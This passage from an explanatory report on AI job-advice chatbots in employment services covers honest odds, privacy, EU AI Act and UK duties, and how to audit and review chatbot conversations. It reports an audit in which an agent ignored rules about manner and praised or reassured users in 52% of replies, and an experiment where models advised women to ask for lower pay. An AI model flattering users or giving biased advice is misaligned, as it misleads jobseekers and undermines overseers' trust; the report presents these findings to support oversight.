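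Jobseekers also have no real choice between an AI adviser and a human if they must wait six weeks to see the human. The Jobs and careers service's *About us* describes the new British service as "digital where possible, human when needed". Jobseekers should be able to decide when they need a human, and a work coach should not treat that choice as a lack of effort.

### Should it tell people their odds?

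Many jobseekers overestimate their chances, as most did in the German comparison of predictions. If an adviser told them candidly which jobs they were unlikely to get, they could apply for others sooner.

But bad news could discourage people who are already searching too little, like some of the French "pessimists" who needed encouragement. A low estimate may also be wrong, because profiling models often misjudge individuals, and a chatbot that makes up a percentage from a conversation has even less information.

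The adviser can avoid much of this problem by giving odds for applications instead of people. "You are unlikely to find work" is a verdict on a person, and it gives her nothing to do. Information about how often applications succeed can help her plan. If each application has a chance p of success, and the results are independent, then:

chance of at least one offer from n applications = 1 − (1 − p)^n

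In the French study of job recommendations, the success rate per application was 2% for jobs that matched a jobseeker's preferences and 6% for jobs chosen because she was likely to be hired. At those rates, she would need about 34 applications of the first kind to have an even chance of an offer, but only about 11 of the second. These figures assume that results are independent, so they are optimistic for some people, since the same missing licence can cause every application to fail. They still show that rejection is normal and that a different mix of jobs would help.

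An adviser should give someone's odds of finding work only where it has real data on hiring, and otherwise say that it doesn't know. It should always answer honestly if someone asks, and raise the odds unprompted before an expensive or irreversible step, such as paying for a course. A service could test whether this discourages people by randomly varying how its adviser presents the same odds and comparing how many people in each group are in work a year later.

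### When should it press for a wider search?

All the codes favour respecting what the client wants. NCDA warns advisers against imposing values that conflict with a client's goals, and the ICF standards call for a mostly non-directive approach. Clients also know things about themselves that no database contains. For example, a former nurse who refuses to consider care work may have left nursing because of an assault.

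However, a jobseeker's preference may reflect which jobs they happen to know about. An adviser that only followed the first request would not have helped the jobseekers in Edinburgh who had been searching narrowly, and who got more interviews once they saw related occupations. Always deferring to jobseekers' requests also favours confident people, who are more likely to ask for ambitious jobs.

The evidence for pressing harder is weak, though, since similar suggestions did not get more of the French optimists into work. A reasonable rule is for the adviser to suggest alternatives once, explain why they might suit the person, and ask why if the person says no. The answer may reveal a constraint that the adviser should have asked about. The adviser should then help with the job the person wants, and suggest alternatives again only if something changes, such as two months passing without an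 interview.

This restraint matters more when the agency runs the adviser. A friend can keep suggesting warehouse work to a jobseeker, but if a chatbot from the office that pays her benefit does the same, she may reasonably take the suggestion as an instruction.

### How much should it know about the person?

Better advice requires personal information, and the most useful details are often sensitive. Without them, a chatbot may recommend a job that involves lifting to someone with a bad back, or a course for a job that someone can't legally do because of a criminal record. Refusing to collect any of this information would protect privacy, but people with the most complicated lives would get worse advice.

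Sensitive information can also count against the person who gives it. An agency could use it in decisions about benefits, and the model could draw crude conclusions from it and, for example, offer less ambitious jobs to everyone who mentions depression. JobHelp tells jobseekers not to enter personal information into an AI tool before checking that the platform is trustworthy, but few could judge that for themselves.

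The adviser often needs to know what a condition prevents, not what the condition is. "I can't lift more than 10 kilos" is enough to filter out unsuitable jobs without a diagnosis. "I have to finish by half past five" works as well as an account of a separation and a custody agreement. NCDA's rule that advisers ask for private information only when it benefits the working relationship leads to the same approach. The adviser should explain why it is asking, accept "I'd rather not say" and still give the best general answer it can.

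This approach has limits. Someone with epilepsy may need advice about driving jobs that depends on the diagnosis itself, and a person who is better at describing an illness than its effects might leave out something important. These users should be able to choose between disclosing the condition and speaking to a human adviser.

The choice is harder when the assistant remembers earlier visits. If it remembers the nursery's closing time, the mother doesn't have to explain it each time, but if it also remembers her writing in one bad week that she couldn't cope, that remark could affect its suggestions for months. Anthropic has promised users of the GOV.UK assistant control over what it remembers, but many people never change a default setting. By default, the assistant should keep practical constraints, show them to her at the next visit so that she can correct them, and forget anything about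 her health or state of mind unless she asks it to remember.

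## Who should check the advice, and how?

Caseworkers see profiles and can correct them, though few do, but a jobseeker may act on a chatbot's advice before anyone at the employment service has seen it. The service therefore has to test the chatbot before release, read a sample of its conversations afterwards, and have staff ready to take over when a question is too risky for the chatbot to answer. The law requires less of this for advice chatbots than for profiling, because lawmakers were mainly worried about tools that feed into official decisions.

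### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for recruiting or selecting workers and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count unemployment benefits and employment and training services as essential. They also treat a system as high-risk if it ranks applications for unemployment support, because the ranking affects how soon people get help.

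A model used to decide which jobseekers can have a training place would therefore be high-risk, and so, probably, would the Flemish model used to decide whom to telephone first. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory work can fall outside this category, unless they profile people. AMS won its case in Austria by showing that its advisers made the decisions, but a caseworker's involvement would not take a profiling model out of the high-risk category.

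The Act may still not cover simple tools. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Poland's questionnaire, which uses points that officials chose, would probably not count as AI. Whether a plain regression like Austria's counts is debatable.

Most advice chatbots seem to fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission gives the example of a system that ranks vacancies for a candidate and shows the results only to that candidate. It isn't high-risk, because the candidate controls it and it plays no part in an employer's selection. But a similar system is high-risk if caseworkers at an employment agency use its rankings, so a service could change its chatbot's legal category by also showing the recommendations to caseworkers.

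The draft's treatment of questions about benefits is odder. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about someone's application for care benefits is high-risk, because it influences the decision. None of the draft's examples for benefits and public services is a chatbot that answers the claimant directly. Such a chatbot is probably not high-risk if it only explains general rules, although a claimant is less likely than a case handler to notice a mistake. If it tells a claimant that she doesn't qualify for a course, a court might decide that it has assessed her eligibility.

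### What the Act requires, and when

| Duty | Profiling model that rations support | Chatbot that advises only the jobseeker | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to exploit people's vulnerability | Yes | Yes | February 2025 |
| To tell people they are talking to a machine | Only if they interact with it | Yes | August 2026 |
| Human oversight and record-keeping | Yes | Probably not | December 2027 |
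| Impact assessment before use | Yes | Probably not | December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision | Yes | Probably not | Formally August 2026 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the exploitation of vulnerabilities as a banned practice. The ban covers AI that exploits someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It could apply to a chatbot that pressed people in debt to borrow money for a worthless course, but probably not to one that recommended the same course by mistake.

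The duty to tell users that a chatbot is a machine began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after the Commission published its guidelines on the duty, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). The notice must be clear and given no later than the first interaction, although EM Law (2026) notes an exception where it is obvious that the user is talking to AI. The notice doesn't tell a jobseeker who can read the conversation, which she also needs to know.

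The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and public services. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply, so jobseekers may wait longer for protection from older profiling models.

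Once the duties apply, a service using a high-risk system will have to give trained staff the authority to oversee it. They must be able to override it, and its design should help them stay aware of automation bias. Polish counsellors had the power to override their system too, so a service should also measure what its staff actually correct.

The European Commission's *Recital 96* explains that public bodies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they use it. They must set out who could be harmed, how, and what people can do about it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that national authorities may demand stricter assessments than the Act's minimum. An employment service could choose to assess its advice chatbot in the same way, and so find out before launch, with little effort, if nobody had planned for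 users with weak language skills.

The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to an explanation to decisions based on a high-risk system that significantly affect someone and, in their view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must be good enough to let people challenge the decision. The right has formally applied since August 2026, but it may be hard to use before December 2027, when the rules on which systems are high-risk start to apply. It would be little help to someone who followed bad advice from a chatbot, because they made the decision themselves.

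### Britain's general laws

The AI Act doesn't normally cover a service offered only in Britain. Britain has relied on general laws and official guidance instead. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people subject to a significant automated decision the right to receive information about it, put their case, obtain human intervention and contest it. But advice is not a decision, so these rights would not help a claimant misled by the AI work assistant. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect women, disabled people and other groups. That is a good reason for DWP to test whether its chatbot gives equal advice, but the law doesn't prescribe a test.

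The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard fits chatbots better because it covers tools that deal directly with the public, as well as tools that influence decisions. The government asks departments to publish a record of each tool. Outsiders can use the record to learn what a chatbot is for and what data it uses, but somebody still has to check the chatbot's answers.

Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, published *DWP's approach to innovation* on 21 October 2026. The report examined six examples of innovation and found that DWP was experimenting in valuable ways, adjusting its approach to the level of risk, and piloting and refining new ideas before expanding them. However, DWP had more to do to share what it learned across the department and to make staff confident about trying new things. Poor sharing is particularly dangerous with a chatbot,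 because if one jobcentre discovers that the chatbot is confusing two benefits, every other jobcentre needs to know that day.

### Does the chatbot follow its instructions?

A service can put many of its rules into the chatbot's hidden instructions, but it then has to check whether the chatbot follows them. Nepal and colleagues did this for the agent in the American trial of career exercises, where people who used the agent ended up slightly more doubtful about their plans than people who filled in a form. They analysed all 17,930 messages from 185 people's conversations. Two people first coded a sample of 200 messages by hand. The researchers then tested AI models against the human coding and used the best ones to label the rest.

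| Instruction | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Use a scripted ending | Did so in 98% of sessions |
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Ask only one question at a time | Asked several in 39% of replies |
| Get at least 15 responses from the user | Managed it in 7% of sessions |
| Don't automatically validate everything | Praised or reassured the user in 52% of replies |
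| Ask gently challenging questions | Challenged the user in 1.2% of replies |

The trial's two studies used different versions of the instructions. The first version did not mention challenging the user, and the agent challenged users in 1.1% of replies. The second version asked for challenges, which seems to have made no difference, although the participants were also different. More than half of the people in the second study never received a challenge.

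Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that can be checked by counting, and ignored rules about its manner. This slightly oversimplifies the results, since the agent also broke two rules that are easy to count, but a service can at least detect those failures. It could replace "don't be overly agreeable" with a limit of one praising phrase per reply, as they suggest, and no praise in a reply that asks the user to decide something. To challenge users, they propose a second model used only to raise one objection per session, with a record of whether it did.

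The human coders could not properly check whether the agent followed some instructions. They often disagreed about the rare replies that might count as a challenge. They also could not tell whether the agent was agreeing with bad plans, because nobody can objectively score a stranger's career choice. An employment service can check more, such as whether a recommended course exists and whether the wage quoted for a job is right.

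The audit also showed that the share of the agent's replies that kept to the length limit fell from 82% early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth exchange. A service that tests its chatbot with single questions could miss this decline.

A chatbot can also do harm by following its instructions. The agent was supposed to get people to settle on a goal or a next step, and when someone did not choose, it almost always asked again. People who received more of these demands were more doubtful about their careers at the end, even after adjusting for their initial doubt. The demands may not have caused the doubt, since undecided people would receive more of them. Flattery could also have explained the doubt, but the people the agent praised most did no worse than the others. An employment service therefore needs to check what happens to jobseekers as well as whether its chatbot follows its instructions.

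### How many conversations to read

Reviewers first need a written definition of a serious error. It might be an answer that could cost someone a job, a benefit payment or a substantial sum of money, or that misses a sign of danger. If a share p of conversations contains such an error, and a service reads n conversations chosen at random, then:

chance of seeing at least one serious error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

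If 1% of conversations contain a serious error, reviewers who read 300 have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they find none, the rate is probably below 1%, but it need not be zero. At a rate of 0.1%, they would have only a 26% chance of finding an error in 300 conversations, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. In a national service with 100,000 conversations a month, that rate would still mean 100 serious errors a month.

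It takes many more reviews to find out whether one group gets worse advice than another. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of reviews in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A service would need about 2,300 reviews in each group to tell a serious-error rate of 1% from one of 2%. With a monthly sample of 300, it could therefore fail to notice that people who write in poor English get serious errors twice as often as everyone else.

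A service can find more serious errors with the same number of reviews by reading more of the risky conversations. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 conversations mention benefits or sanctions, and that 5% of these contain a serious error, compared with 0.5% of the rest. A random sample of 300 would find about two errors. Reading 150 of the risky conversations and 150 of the others would find about eight. The service must then weight the error rates from the two samples by the number of conversations of each type, or it will greatly overstate the overall error rate.

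Even thousands of reviews can't show what the chatbot would have told someone else who asked the same question, so the service should also test it with pairs of invented questions that differ only in the person's name, sex, age or disability. It can run thousands of these tests before release and repeat them whenever the developer updates the model. The questions should include realistic spelling mistakes and muddled accounts, because polished test questions are easier to answer than many real ones.

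AI models could screen every conversation, as they did in the audit, and people could check a sample of the models' judgements. This would make rare errors much easier to find, but an AI reviewer may share the chatbot's faults. All four models in the experiment on pay advice recommended lower salaries for women, so one of them might well have approved another's answer.

### Referral to a person

Reviews come too late for the person in the conversation, so the chatbot also has to recognise when to stop and refer her to someone. Clear triggers would include a possible sanction, a deadline in the next few days, homelessness, a threat of self-harm, or a plan to pay a large sum for a course. The service should write fixed wording for these cases. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the agent used its scripted responses to crises and to requests to stop when they were called for, which is encouraging,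 but there were only a handful of such cases.

A referral is useful only if somebody answers in time. If 3% of 10,000 weekly users each need 20 minutes with a person, the service needs 100 hours of staff time a week, or about three full-time staff. With only one, the queue would grow by about 200 people a week, and claimants could lose money that earlier advice would have saved them. A service that can't provide enough staff should open the chatbot to fewer people.

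The person who takes over from the chatbot should not be the one who decides on sanctions. If the user agrees, that person should be able to see what she has already explained. Reviewers should also look for referrals that the chatbot failed to make, because counting only those it made would favour a chatbot that failed to detect any problems.

### Complaints, corrections and records

According to *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to the authority that enforces it. But a wrong answer about benefits may not break the Act, so an employment service needs its own complaints process. A jobseeker should be able to flag an answer inside the conversation and get a reply from a person within a few days. The service should then correct the answer for everyone who may have received it.

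If DWP found that its assistant had been describing a training scheme wrongly for a week, it could not use the anonymised conversations to contact the people affected. One solution would be to give each conversation a reference number that only the user keeps. The department could publish the numbers of affected conversations, and a claimant could quote hers to prove what the assistant had told her. She should not face a sanction for following official advice that turned out to be wrong, whatever the terms of use say.

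Users should be able to see and download their own record. It should include the conversation, the date, the version of the chatbot, any official page the chatbot relied on and anything it has stored about them. This would let a benefits adviser see where a mistake came from. But a saved record is a risk for someone who shares a phone with a controlling partner, so users should also be able to hide or delete it.

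A serious error should lead to an incident report that explains what the chatbot told the person, what harm followed and what the service changed. Errors caught before they did harm should be reported too, because the same error could harm someone else. Publishing the reports without personal details would help other services and the separate team building the GOV.UK assistant. It would also address the National Audit Office's concern about lessons that stay in one part of DWP.

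### Releasing a chatbot in stages

The first stage should involve only staff and invented jobseekers. Next, a few hundred volunteers could use the chatbot while a person reads every conversation the same day. The service could then offer it in some jobcentres, and eventually nationwide. The service should decide beforehand what result would stop it from moving to the next stage, because managers who have promised a launch date will find reasons to accept a poor result.

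The choice of rule matters. Suppose a service wants to reject a chatbot with serious errors in 1% of conversations and accept one with errors in 0.1%:

| Rule for moving to the next stage | Chance that a 1% chatbot passes | Chance that a 0.1% chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| No serious errors in 300 reviews | 5% | 74% |
| At most four serious errors in 1,000 reviews | 3% | Over 99% |

The first rule would hold back the better chatbot about a quarter of the time and is slightly more likely to pass the worse one, even though it sounds stricter because it allows no errors. Reading the extra 700 conversations is worthwhile, provided the service helps anyone harmed by the errors it finds, whether or not the chatbot passes.

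Staged release also makes a randomised trial easy to arrange. If DWP drew lots to decide which jobcentres got the chatbot first, those still waiting would form a control group. DWP could then compare employment, earnings, sanctions and abandoned courses between the two groups. Some offices should offer a written exercise instead, since the chatbots in earlier trials did no better than a written exercise on the main measures.

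Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise in employment from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800 people in each group if everyone uses the chatbot. Randomising whole jobcentres requires more, because people in the same area face the same employers. The number grows by this factor:

1 + (people per jobcentre − 1) × similarity of their outcomes

If each jobcentre had 100 people in the trial and the similarity were 0.01 (a plausible but invented figure), the trial would need about twice as many people, or about 195 jobcentres in each group. Britain has enough jobcentres for this. Low take-up would increase the number needed further, and a three-month trial would be too short to show whether anyone kept a job for six months.

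### Privacy, staff time and habit

Checking conversations means that strangers read them. Jobseekers may have written about depression, debt or a violent partner, and if they know that staff might read their words, they may leave out what an adviser most needs to know. Removing names is not enough to hide who they are, because a small town may have only one former bakery manager with a son at a particular school. Nepal and colleagues found no direct identifiers in their transcripts, but they published only paraphrases because the text could still mention schools, employers and relatives.

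Reviewers should work separately from benefit staff, see only the conversations in their sample, and have no power to pass on evidence for a sanction. Before users start, the service should tell them about any circumstances in which reviewers may share what they read, such as an immediate threat to life. Letting people opt out of review would protect privacy better, but it would make the sample less reliable if people with the most sensitive problems opted out most often.

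Testing for unequal advice creates another conflict, because the service can't compare disabled and non-disabled users without knowing who is disabled. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council widened the legal grounds for using such data. Organisations that use AI may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Paired tests with invented users need no personal data, so a service should start with those and ask volunteers for sensitive details only if the tests leave an important question open.

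Routine checks take little staff time. If each review takes ten minutes, 300 reviews take 50 hours, while the 4,600 needed to compare two groups would take one full-time person about 21 weeks. DWP spent £10.6 billion on services and running costs in 2025–26, so it could afford both. A small country's employment service might do the larger comparison once a year, or share the work with other services that use the same model.

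A harder problem is that reviewers may stop reading carefully and approve conversations by habit when 99 out of 100 are fine. If a chatbot makes serious errors in 1% of conversations and reviewers catch only half of them, reviewers who check 300 conversations have a 78% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 95% if they caught every error. The reported error rate will also be about half the true one.

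A service can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some among the conversations, just as it could test caseworkers with wrong risk scores. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors and report real errors in 0.9% of conversations, the true rate is probably about 1.5% (0.9 / 0.6), assuming that the planted errors are no easier to spot than real ones and that the reported errors are real. The service should also avoid Poland's mistake of requiring a written reason only from staff who disagree with the computer. It could require reviewers who approve an answer about benefits to record which official rule the answer matches, which takes a minute but is difficult to do without reading the answer.

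The service's own staff can do most of the checking, since they know the rules and can fix mistakes quickly. But they should not choose the sample or the planted errors, because their managers will want the chatbot to succeed. An audit office, an ombudsman or a university team could choose both and publish the results. It should also have access to the chatbot's hidden instructions. Without them, it might find that the chatbot never mentions a certain kind of course but be unable to tell whether the omission was deliberate.
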